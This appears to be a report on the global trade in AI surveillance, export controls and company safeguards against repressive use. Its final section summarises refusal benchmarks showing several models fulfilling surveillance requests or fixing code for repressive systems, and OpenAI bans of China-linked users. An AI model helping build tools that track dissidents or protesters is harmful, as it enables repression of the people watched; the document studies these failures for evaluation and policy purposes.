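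The database also counts every deal once, whatever its size. The researchers know the value of only about 5% of the deals, and among those the median is $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the rest. They include sales between private companies, reasoning that contractors often resell to governments. One entry is the German firm Bosch's security equipment for a bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. Another is an Israeli sale that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets, so the database covers more than face recognition. Secret sales are missing, and the data end in 2021.

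### How many governments have these systems

Feldstein's index covers the simpler question of whether a government has any AI surveillance. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) found it in 75 of 176 countries, and *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) found it in 97 of 179.

| Type of system | Countries in 2019 | Countries in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
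| Public face recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing, such as crime prediction | 52 | 69 |
| Smart city or safe city | 56 | 64 |
| Social media monitoring | not counted | 38 |
| Any of these | 75 | 97 |

Some of the growth may come from the new category and from longer searching. One full-time researcher and some volunteers compiled the first edition from public sources. A country with a single pilot counts the same as China. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* objected that the 2019 edition obscured how much more China uses the technology than Western democracies do, and that its lists of key companies contained basic errors. Feldstein revised parts of the edition in response. The trade study used his sources, so the two are not independent, although its main results hold with or without the deals it added.

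In 2019 Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Huawei alone was in at least 50. The largest supplier outside China, Japan's NEC, was in 14, IBM was in 11, and the data analysis firm Palantir was in nine.

Democracies buy these systems too. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) reports that 52 of the 97 countries with such systems were democracies. Military spending predicted ownership better than type of government did, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had such systems in 2019. Brookings (2020), an American think tank, found little correlation between how democratic a country was and whether it adopted Chinese surveillance technology. This is compatible with the tilt in the trade study, which appears only after adjusting for wealth and distance and comparing with other goods.

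### What American companies sold to Chinese police

China also bought much of its own system from abroad. An Associated Press investigation concluded that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance firms over 25 years, as Kang (2025) reports in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*. The investigation drew on leaked emails, classified blueprints that a whistleblower took out of the country, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews.

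In 2009, according to the blueprints, IBM worked with the state-owned defense contractor Huadi on the second phase of the Golden Shield, the police system whose effects on spending and arrests Xu studied. IBM also licensed a Shanghai firm to sell Chinese police its i2 software for analyzing suspects. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until American sanctions ended the partnerships. In 2019 Dell's official WeChat account promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" that Dell had made with a Chinese surveillance firm.

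The companies that replied said they had obeyed export law. IBM said any dealings it had with Chinese agencies were old and that it had barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. Nvidia said it makes no surveillance systems and does not work with Chinese police. A trade law expert told the AP that the sales fell into a legal gray area.

The headline figure of billions covers far more than recognition systems. Much of what the companies sold was databases, servers, storage and mapping software that any large office might buy. A leaked ledger of purchases for the Golden Shield shows tens of millions of dollars' worth of products from firms such as IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft. Still, to search faces, police need storage to hold the images and chips to compare them. Feldstein's index leaves out such supporting technology, and the trade database mainly lists announced deals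 for surveillance systems, so both understate American firms' role.

American sales to China slowed considerably from 2019, after Washington imposed sanctions over Xinjiang, and Chinese suppliers took over some of the business. Contracts to maintain the older American equipment remain common. Kang reports that German, Japanese and Korean firms also sold to China, but that American firms were by far the biggest suppliers.

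Wealthy governments tend to buy from several countries at once. In Saudi Arabia, Feldstein found Huawei building safe cities, NEC selling face recognition cameras, the British arms maker BAE supplying mass surveillance systems and Google setting up cloud servers. An Israeli defense contractor, Elbit Systems, has built dozens of towers in Arizona that can spot a person 7.5 miles away. If one seller withdrew from a market like Saudi Arabia, the government would have others to buy from.

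### Safe city packages and the loans behind them

Huawei and its competitors sell many of their systems in "safe city" packages, which link street cameras to a police command center. Huawei says it installed 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance systems in Nairobi, connected to a center that supports 9,000 officers at 195 police stations. It also says that policing became more efficient and detentions rose, but Feldstein quotes no figures for either.

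According to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), researchers at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain and their African partners found that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on smart city surveillance systems, most of them supplied by Chinese companies. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million, together more than half of the total. Mauritius, with about 1.26 million people, spent roughly $360 per person, compared with about $2 in Nigeria. The researchers call the total a minimum because they had no figures for two of the 11 countries and incomplete accounts for the others.

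Few of these governments paid the full price up front. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which the Export-Import Bank of China (China Exim), a state bank, might lend $250 million on condition that the borrower buys cameras from Hikvision and a command center that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. Feldstein reports that such loans matter most in countries such as Kenya, Laos and Uganda, which might not otherwise get the technology. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) also lists availability and affordability among the reasons African leaders buy from China.

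Nigeria financed most of its contract with ZTE for CCTV in Abuja with a Chinese loan. allAfrica's *The $470 Million Abuja CCTV Scandal* reports that the government awarded the contract in 2010 for $470 million and that China Exim lent $399.5 million of this, leaving the government to fund $70.5 million, or 15%. The loan allowed ten years' grace and then ten years to repay, according to allAfrica's *Reps Begin Probe of Failed $460m Abuja CCTV Project Amid Rising Insecurity*. Excluding interest, Nigeria would repay about $40 million a year from 2020 to 2030. The ministers who signed the contract left most of the bill to their successors. Cheap credit therefore increases surveillance, as a fall in camera prices would, but it does not lower the cost of each hour of observation.

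In the trade study, Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI than their other characteristics predicted. They got similar results for separate kinds of official finance. Loans for a particular camera project might still have decided whether that project went ahead, and a comparison of whole countries could easily miss that.

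The packages include services as well as equipment. In CIVICUS's interview *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the African report, says that suppliers provide software, training and continuing technical support, and that buyers come to depend on them for maintenance and upgrades. A police force without its own engineers can therefore start quickly, but it cannot easily change suppliers or refuse a higher price later.

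Vendors' employees may also do some of the enforcement work. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians in Uganda and Zambia had helped officials intercept opponents' messages and track their phones. Huawei denied wrongdoing, and the governments disputed the account, according to African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*. If the Journal's report is right, Huawei employed some of the people who carried out the surveillance, so a study of police staffing would not count them.

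### Systems that do not work

Fortune (2016) reported that Nigeria's project had come to almost nothing six years after the contract. Ahmed Rufai, who had run the state's satellite company, told legislators that the system worked when engineers finished and tested it in 2012, but that the government never released money to run it. Nigeria Communications Week's *Rufai Explains Why Abuja, Lagos CCTV Cameras are not Functional* puts the running cost at 11 billion naira a month, or about $70 million at the time. Seven months at that rate would exceed the price of the whole system, so the figure may be yearly. Legislators opened another inquiry in October 2025, and allAfrica's *Reps Probe $460m Abuja CCTV Project Funded By China Loan* quotes one who complained that Nigeria was paying heavily for a contract that did not function.

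The price of the 2010 contract equals the African study's total for Nigeria. If the researchers counted this contract, almost a quarter of the study's $2 billion went to a system that barely operated. Nigerian states later bought other cameras. Lagos installed about 13,000 from 2016 and then 10,000 more with face recognition, according to Tech Africa News (2026).

Working systems have not clearly reduced crime either. The African researchers found no compelling evidence of a reduction in any of the 11 countries. Feldstein notes that after Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, total crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat over the next several years. Crime might have risen faster without the cameras. Officials and experts in the Philippines told him that their government's Chinese equipment was "security theater", meant mainly to intimidate.

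### Whether imports increase repression

A surveillance system that does little against robbery may still help a government find its critics. Wakabi says that Uganda and Zimbabwe use AI surveillance, including face recognition, to identify and monitor protesters and opposition leaders, even after protests have ended. In Mozambique, authorities have reportedly put cameras in areas where the opposition is strong, though those areas may also be crowded, which could explain the cameras. Neither the interview nor the researchers' summary gives the number of people arrested because of a match.

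Kenya casts doubt on the claim that these systems stop protests from forming. Despite Nairobi's cameras, young Kenyans used phones and livestreams to organize mass demonstrations in 2024 and 2025. African Arguments reports that Amnesty International linked the crackdown to at least 128 deaths and more than 3,000 arrests. In Dragu and Lupu's terms, Kenya had not reached the point where prevention replaces violence. Amnesty's account of the state's methods concerns online intimidation, disinformation and surveillance, so it does not show how much the street cameras contributed to the crackdown.

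Beraja and colleagues looked for a statistical link between imports and political decline. Among autocracies and weak democracies, election quality fell further between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. One of the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount in such years became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. A gap at least that wide in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in nine.

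The economists suggest that a government set on tighter control both buys cameras and harasses its opponents, and they do not claim that the imports caused the decline. *Can Big Brother Travel?*, a 2025 thesis at the University of Chicago, used trade, protest and surveillance data to argue that scholars have substantially overstated how far China exports repression. The International Republican Institute's *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* found no apparent unified Chinese strategy to export repression, though the institute still thought the technology exports deserved scrutiny.

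Elections deteriorated about as much in autocracies and weak democracies that bought surveillance AI from the United States in years of unrest as in those that bought from China, although the estimate for American exports is less certain. The buyers' intentions seem to explain the pattern better than the seller's nationality.

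## Sales and procurement before and after export controls

Governments that buy recognition systems can usually choose among sellers from several countries. Export controls are meant to narrow that choice. If a control works, the sellers it covers should sell less, or their customers should pay more, get worse products or cancel projects. Any of these can also happen for other reasons, so measuring a control's effect requires a comparison with sellers and buyers it doesn't cover.

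If a listed camera maker's police sales fall by 10% in the year after the listing and a similar unlisted firm's fall by 6%, the market accounts for six points of the listed firm's decline and the control perhaps for the other four. This estimate can mislead, because the unlisted firm may have picked up the listed firm's customers. If each firm sold 100 systems a year before the listing, and afterward the listed firm sells 90 and the unlisted firm 110, their sales differ by 20 systems even though the police still buy 200 in total. The effect on people under surveillance depends on how many systems the police install and how well those systems work.

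### How the Entity List works

The Entity List is the US government's list of foreign organizations to which nobody may send controlled US goods without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, maintains it. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds organizations by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a firm on the list.

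BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed 28 Chinese organizations over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in the region, including a police college. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech recognition developer iFlytek. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said the listing would keep American technology from being used against defenseless minorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*.

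From October 9, 2019, anyone sending these bodies an item subject to US export rules needed a license, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. It reviewed a few categories case by case, such as medical products that protect against chemical agents. The requirement also applied to a German distributor re-exporting an American chip to Hikvision, and to a Shenzhen wholesaler selling Hikvision the same chip from stock.

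The US Entity List restricts what a listed company can buy but not what it can sell. Hikvision can still sell cameras to a police force in Nairobi, and the listing will affect the force only if parts shortages make the cameras worse, more expensive or late.

It also covers only the organizations it names. In September 2025 BIS published a rule applying the limits to the affiliates of certain listed organizations, then suspended it that November for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. An unlisted subsidiary can therefore buy for its own use, though the seller still needs a license if the listed parent is the end user.

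### Hikvision's accounts

Hikvision's detailed published results are a natural place to look for damage from export controls. The trade site SecurityInformed reported the company's revenue for 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and SEN's *Hikvision Reports Flat Growth Improving Margins* covers the year that followed.

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change from a year earlier | Net profit (billion yuan) |
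|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 92.50 | +3.5% | 12.0 |
| 2025 | 92.51 | +0.01% | 14.2 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 18.5 | +4.0% | 2.0 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 20.7 | +11.8% | 2.8 |

(The 2024 profit is calculated from the 18.5% increase that SEN reports for 2025.) Of the 2025 revenue, 27.2 billion yuan ($3.8 billion), or 29%, came from abroad, and the remaining 65.3 billion yuan came from China.

The table starts more than four years after the listing, so it cannot show whether sales dipped in 2020, but it does show that Hikvision found enough parts to remain a very large and profitable company. According to Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), overseas sales and newer lines of business together overtook its main domestic business for the first time in 2024. Foreign customers still account for a minority of sales, as the 29% figure shows.

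Growth stopped in 2025, but export controls are only one possible reason. Chinese local governments pay most of the cost of domestic security, so police suppliers sell less when those governments' budgets are tight, regardless of US policy. Some Western governments have separately restricted purchases of Chinese cameras. The pandemic disrupted the first years after the listing, so sales in those years are also hard to interpret. In Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), management told shareholders that it had gradually shifted its focus from revenue growth to the quality of its operations, amid significant changes at home and abroad.

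The profit figures are also hard to reconcile with a company struggling to replace American parts. In the first quarter of 2026 its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, rose by more than four percentage points to 49%. If the listing had made components much more expensive, the margin should have shrunk, unless customers were paying the difference. The rise could have come from cheaper Chinese components, higher prices or turning down less profitable contracts. Higher prices would constrain the police who buy the cameras, but company-wide margins don't show which of these causes was responsible.

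Some of the cost of the listing could be in research. Hikvision says it spent more than $8 billion on research and development in the six years to 2025, more than 10% of its revenue each year. If a tenth of that (an invented share) went on redesigning products to avoid American parts, the listing would have cost about $130 million a year, or roughly 1% of the company's 2025 revenue.

Hikvision may also not be representative of the other firms. It had more than 34,000 employees when the United States listed it, and Dahua had 16,000. Companies that mainly write recognition software have less hardware to sell and may depend more on advanced chips for training their models, so the same listing could hurt them more. They also lost standing abroad. Within days, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was reviewing a joint project with SenseTime because of the listing, according to a Bloomberg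 report relayed by WorldECR (2019), a publication on export controls.

### A study of patents

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) measures patents instead of sales, but it has a comparison group, which company accounts lack. It compares the change in fields of Chinese technology under American restrictions with the change in other fields over the same period. American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields relative to the others. Applications from other countries and from Chinese inventors did not fall significantly.

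Chinese applications for US patents fell by 9% to 40% compared with Chinese applications to the European and international patent offices. The study also found that the decline spread to Chinese firms' applications in all overseas markets, perhaps because companies that had aimed at American customers had less reason to innovate.

The results suggest that the restrictions reduced exchange between the two countries, but they are much weaker evidence about police cameras. A patent protects an invention in a particular market, so a Chinese firm that expects no American customers has little reason to file in the United States, even if it keeps improving the product it sells to the police at home. The estimates also cover whole fields of technology, of which the listed surveillance companies are a small part.

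### Chips, software and rented computing

Company sales could hold up even if the products got worse, so sales alone don't show how the controls affected the chips and software inside them. The controls clearly affected suppliers, ending Nvidia's and Intel's partnerships with Chinese camera makers. Yet Kang found from procurement records that both firms' chips remained critical to Chinese policing systems in 2025.

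Part of the reason is that the 2019 rule applied to named buyers, which included Xinjiang's police but not Tibet's. Dell and VMware, then its subsidiary, sold cloud software and storage devices to police and to bodies that supply police with data in Tibet and Xinjiang, even in 2022. Dell says it follows export controls. An American ban on selling policing equipment to China, imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, does not cover general-purpose products such as servers.

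A company that cannot buy chips may also be able to rent them. In 2018 Landasoft, the Shanghai firm that had sold IBM's i2 software to Chinese police, opened accounts with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon says Landasoft used its services very little, for a short time, and not for its software in Xinjiang. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China* reports that four US proposals to close this gap failed after more than 100 lobbyists for technology companies and their trade associations got involved.

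In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted some remote use of advanced chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) limits chip exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Its stated aim is to stop those companies from training advanced AI models in ways that threaten American security and foreign policy interests. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see.

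The rule does not directly reach a police bureau that runs a recognition program on servers in its own building, because the bureau uses no overseas data center. It would affect surveillance later, if Chinese developers trained weaker models and police systems then relied on them. This is plausible for systems that search footage from a written description, but less so for face matching, which was already very accurate by 2018.

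Higher chip prices alone would change little. At the prices used earlier, a cheap model that looks at one frame every ten seconds costs 86 cents per camera per day, and checking its alerts costs $1.44. A guard watching 16 screens costs $30 per camera per day. If controls tripled the price of computing, the software's total would rise from $2.30 to $4.03, still about a seventh of the cost of the guard. Computing prices would have to rise about 33-fold before the software cost as much as the guard. These figures use American wages, and a Chinese guard would cost less. A shortage is different, because a police force that cannot get enough chips has to postpone the project or use a smaller model.

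In *China's security state sells an AI dream*, Wang describes a 2025 conference in Beijing where technology executives and government researchers presented their products to police from across the country. Several presenters acknowledged that American restrictions had made their plans harder to carry out, and promised to overcome this with Chinese alternatives. The admission is credible because they had some reason to play down such problems to the police, their potential customers. But they gave no figures, and a vendor can also use foreign sanctions to explain a delay or to ask for state support.

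Two of the companies listed in 2019 were at the conference. An iFlytek manager said that its speech model recognized 74 foreign languages and 202 Chinese dialects, and that the firm did limited work with police in minority regions. He presented this as protecting minority languages, while human rights groups accuse iFlytek of helping the state monitor minorities by voice. After six years on the Entity List, iFlytek was still offering such products, though Wang could not tell how many of the systems on show worked.

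Worse products may not reduce repression either. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI and surveillance at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that surveillance does not need to be very accurate to work, since people who believe they are being watched will think twice. If she is right, a control that makes a system less accurate mainly produces more false alerts, which harm innocent people.

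### The American proposal on foreign police

Listing companies one at a time leaves out unlisted buyers and sellers. In July 2024, BIS (2024) proposed controls on a whole class of customers it called foreign-security end users, which includes foreign police. The proposal would have controlled both goods and the support Americans give these customers, such as technical help.

The rule that BIS proposed in 2024 included two new controls on face recognition technology. One would cover systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024). This would have controlled the product itself, whoever bought it. A developer could still argue that its software was designed for airport gates or phone security and just happened to work on crowds.

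Public comment on the BIS proposal closed on September 27, 2024. In February 2026 a website that tracks federal rules still listed it as a proposal, so it could not yet have constrained anyone. A final rule would have been a useful test of export controls, because it would have applied from a single date to American face recognition firms selling to foreign police but not to their European competitors.

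### The EU's license requirement

The EU has a type of export control that the United States only proposed, one based on a product's use rather than a list of customers. Its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, lists items that need an export license. Article 5 adds a catch-all clause for unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which need a license if the authorities tell the exporter that they are or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter who becomes aware of such an intention must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a license.

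The definition of a cyber-surveillance item narrows the clause considerably. The item must be specially designed for the covert surveillance of people, by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analyzing data from information and telecommunication systems. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explains how this applies to cameras and face recognition:

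- Cameras that film people in public spaces are not covered, however sharp their pictures, because they do not collect data from such systems.
- Software that analyzes stored video, including face recognition, may be covered, but only if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its design.
- A complete system that combines cameras with AI could also be covered.

Surveillance counts as covert when people cannot objectively expect it. Even surveillance with a visible camera can be covert if the operator uses the pictures for a purpose that people do not know about. Metro passengers may expect cameras to deter thieves, but not expect the police to use them to trace people who attended a protest. But the same software can find a thief or a missing child, so its developer can say that covert surveillance was never its main purpose.

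Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reached a similar view in October 2024, writing that it was hard to see how a system that draws on publicly visible cameras would meet the definition. They found that exporters had made limited use of the clause, probably in part because they were unsure how to apply it. The European Parliament and campaigners had wanted controls on biometric tools, but governments had been reluctant to control products with many legitimate uses because they feared disrupting trade in security software.

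Another limit is that the guidelines require an exporter to have positive knowledge of the intended misuse. Knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. Exporters must look into their customers, so they cannot deliberately remain ignorant. But a company that sells a city-wide camera system to an interior ministry with a poor record may find nothing that ties the sale to a specific abuse.

The EU at least publishes figures, which come from the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026).

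| Cyber-surveillance exports | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses granted | 330 | 293 |
| Licenses refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 6% | 4% |

Exporters filed 320 applications for 71 destinations in 2024. Of the applications, 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications, 46 for software that monitors communications and 18 for software that breaks into devices. The remaining 23 were for other items, so face recognition could have made up only a small part of the total.

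The refusal rate may be low because authorities approve almost anything, or because exporters do not apply when they expect a refusal. The totals do not give the reasons for refusals, and a refused sale reduces surveillance only if the buyer cannot get the system elsewhere. The 13 refusals constrained those sales, but the totals exclude the far larger trade in cameras and recognition software that needs no license.

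### Banned in Europe, sold abroad

The EU's AI Act prohibits most live face recognition by police in public places, along with other systems such as face databases built by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. A company that breaks a prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. But the bans apply only to systems that someone places on the EU market or uses in the EU, as AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) points out, or to systems elsewhere that produce results for use in the EU. European companies can therefore sell such systems to police outside the EU.

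EU companies that export live face recognition may need a license under the EU's dual-use regulation, and EU sanctions restrict some surveillance equipment for countries such as Iran and Belarus. But the regulation's surveillance controls cover tools designed for covert surveillance, and police who put up signs announcing live face recognition are not acting covertly. A company can therefore probably sell those police a system that EU law bans in European squares without needing an export license, unless sanctions apply.

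Lawmakers knew about the export gap before they finished the EU's AI Act. Amnesty International complained in *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* that they seemed ready to allow exports of the same technologies they were trying to prohibit at home. The EU amended the act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus, but the export of prohibited systems has still not received meaningful attention, according to the *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that campaigned against much of the package.

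One argument for the present rule is that an export ban might only move sales to Chinese or American suppliers, while a European seller can at least attach conditions and withdraw support. This argument holds only if sellers do attach conditions and enforce them, and it is weaker in markets where one supplier does the maintenance and the buyer cannot easily switch.

### Whether the controls came too late

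The mass detentions in Xinjiang began in late 2016, and the United States listed the region's police almost three years later. By then the cameras and police stations were in place, and export controls don't remove equipment already installed. Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told Kang that China's own capability had been close to zero before it bought American technology. Engineers who had worked for the Xinjiang government said that foreign software had been irreplaceable because of its performance and its compatibility with systems already built on American products. If so, the same restriction would have hurt far more in 2015 than in 2019.

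The history of Landasoft makes that less certain. IBM says it cut ties with the firm in 2014. By April 2015 Landasoft was showing police its own program, which leaked emails and records describe as a copy of IBM's i2, and that autumn it signed contracts with Xinjiang's police. Its software became the platform that flagged residents for detention. Losing IBM as a supplier did little to hinder the police because Landasoft already knew the product well. Databases and chips are harder to copy, so an early control on those might have delayed the police longer.

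Although the controls came late, they probably made China's surveillance industry somewhat less efficient. The presenters in Beijing said the controls did harm, the partnerships with chip makers ended, and companies had to spend money on replacements instead of better products. None of the evidence shows that police installed fewer cameras or detained fewer people as a result.

Even a larger increase in equipment costs might not have had that effect, because much of the expense is for other things. Kang follows the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province whom the authorities track through their train tickets, hotel bookings and phone calls. Police had spent about $37,000 on stopping them from petitioning, according to criminal charges against family members. Men grabbed them at stations and hotels and drove them home, and police tailed the father, so more expensive chips would add little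 to that sum.

China's procurement records allow a closer test. The October 2019 rule put Xinjiang's police on the Entity List but not the police of neighboring provinces, who bought from the same listed companies. Researchers could compare the prices, chip brands and cancellations in both groups' contracts before and after the rule. If Xinjiang's police paid more or waited longer than their neighbors, listing the buyer had a separate effect. If both groups changed in the same way, any effect came through the vendors or from something else, such as China's drive to replace foreign products.

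## Refusal tests, account bans and contract limits on repressive use

Companies that build and sell AI also set their own limits on its use, regardless of government export rules. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests, close the accounts of people who misuse it, or forbid certain uses in its license. A seller can write a limit into a contract and stop serving a customer who breaks it.

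Suppose a ministry uses one company's software to track 1,000 dissidents, and the company cuts it off. Two months later the ministry installs a rival product that costs 20% more. The cutoff has spared the dissidents two months of tracking, or almost none if the ministry kept recording and searches the footage afterward. A cutoff ends the tracking permanently only if no other supplier will serve the ministry and the ministry can't build the software itself. The number of refusals, closed accounts or canceled contracts therefore doesn't show how many people escaped surveillance.

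According to *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), there is little evidence on whether anyone deploys technical safeguards, and public agencies' AI systems almost never come with them switched on.

### What models refuse

Developers train a model to refuse by using examples of requests it should turn down. Some also run a separate program that screens requests and answers.

For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) wrote 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance. They submitted each one to ChatGPT once, through the public website and without logging in, and read every answer. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 requests (60%). It helped with six of the seven requests about physical systems such as camera networks, but with only two of the seven about automated systems that would monitor people with little human review.

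The researchers chose the requests to cover a wide range of tasks, not to match what people usually ask, so the 60% doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Some of the tasks also have innocent uses. For instance, a program that finds one face in a folder of pictures can sort family photos.

An older test, *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025), has 585 requests on political harms, 98 of them about surveillance, and excludes any that could plausibly be benign. An automatic grader judged whether each model had done what the request asked.

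| Model | Weights | Surveillance requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 16% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | Open | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Open | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Open | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 36% |

These models are now old, and the open ones are also much smaller, so the table can't show whether openness itself made them more compliant. The table does help explain the 60%. When Hussain and Vincent ran the same grader on ChatGPT's answers to their plain requests, it counted 57% as fulfilled, compared with 16% for GPT-4o here. The two tests used different models and mixes of subjects, but much of the gap probably comes from the requests that could be innocent, which a model has less reason to refuse.

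Programming makes this problem worse. A request to fix a bug in a police database is the same as a request to fix one in a library catalog. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of authoritarian governments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, such as one to build a system that identifies protest organizers by face recognition. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when the task was a routine change to a program that already served a repressive purpose, all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database and added a routine feature to a system that flagged criticism of officials.

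In those programs the surrounding code made the purpose plain, so the models could have noticed it, but in real work a model may see only a fragment of the code. Hall gives the case for leaving the judgment to people, which is that the same request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from an honest public office or a censor, and a model that refused anything open to misuse would be useless for most legitimate government work. He also thinks models should at least be able to recognize what they are helping to build.

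According to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, Anthropic now uses his scenarios to train and test its models, and Claude Opus 4.8 did better on them than its predecessors. Training on a test makes it a poorer measure, so Hall wants new scenarios that developers have not seen. By July 2026 his leaderboard covered 20 models and 103 scenarios withheld from publication. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post that copied the results, reports that Claude Fable 5 resisted 91% of the scenarios, the Chinese model Kimi K3 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 12% and Llama 4 Maverick none. The exact figures are doubtful, since the post also reports that Llama refused every direct request. Even a rough ranking matters, though, because a state can choose which model to use, and the strictness of the top model makes no difference to it if a capable one at the bottom will do the work.

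If a model refuses to help a state build a tool for reading posts, and the state has no other model to use, its programmers can still build the tool more slowly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a police contractor's programmer costs $300 a day and needs 20 days to build it with a model's help or 30 days without. The refusal then adds ten days and $3,000. At the Chinese wages and model prices used earlier, the finished tool saves about $9,750 on every million posts, so it recovers the $3,000 after about 310,000 posts. Refusals should matter more to a small agency without programmers, or to an official acting alone, than to an interior ministry.

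### Accounts that OpenAI closed

In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts. It thought they were in China because their users wrote in Chinese and worked mainland business hours. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), some users were writing sales pitches for the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant, which they said would read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, look for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China, and pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that such reports had already gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify any of these claims.

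Another user in the group had ChatGPT correct code that appeared to run the monitoring tool. The code referred most often to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool used OpenAI's models to read posts.

The ban cut the operators off from ChatGPT, which they had used for proofreading, translation and programming help, but it did not affect the tool itself. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a single desktop graphics card and can easily tell whether a post announces a demonstration. In the *SocialHarmBench* test it refused about three-quarters of the openly harmful surveillance requests, but a request to sort posts by subject does not look openly harmful. If the operators had to replace ChatGPT with another chatbot, the ban may have delayed them by a day or two.

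OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes similar later cases. One user, apparently working for a government client, wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. The second scheme would not need a language model, since the Golden Shield was already warning police about petitioners' train tickets in the 2000s. OpenAI calls its findings a limited snapshot of individual users and says it saw no large-scale adoption of its models by institutions.

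OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of what happens after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, with memes that OpenAI's models had not made. The refusal had delayed the campaign by two weeks at most.

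Hardly anyone looked at the memes, but the same user's reports also described work much closer to norm enforcement. Officers had arrested and interrogated a young woman suspected of a pro-Taiwan tweet. Operators had filed thousands of complaints about a dissident's replies on X to get the platform to restrict his account. According to one report, 300 people in a single province worked on such operations. Another described teams there experimenting with the open-weight language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with YOLOv8, a vision model that detects objects. OpenAI could not confirm the experiments. If the staffing figure is right, the work was still labor-intensive, and models helped with monitoring, translation and paperwork.

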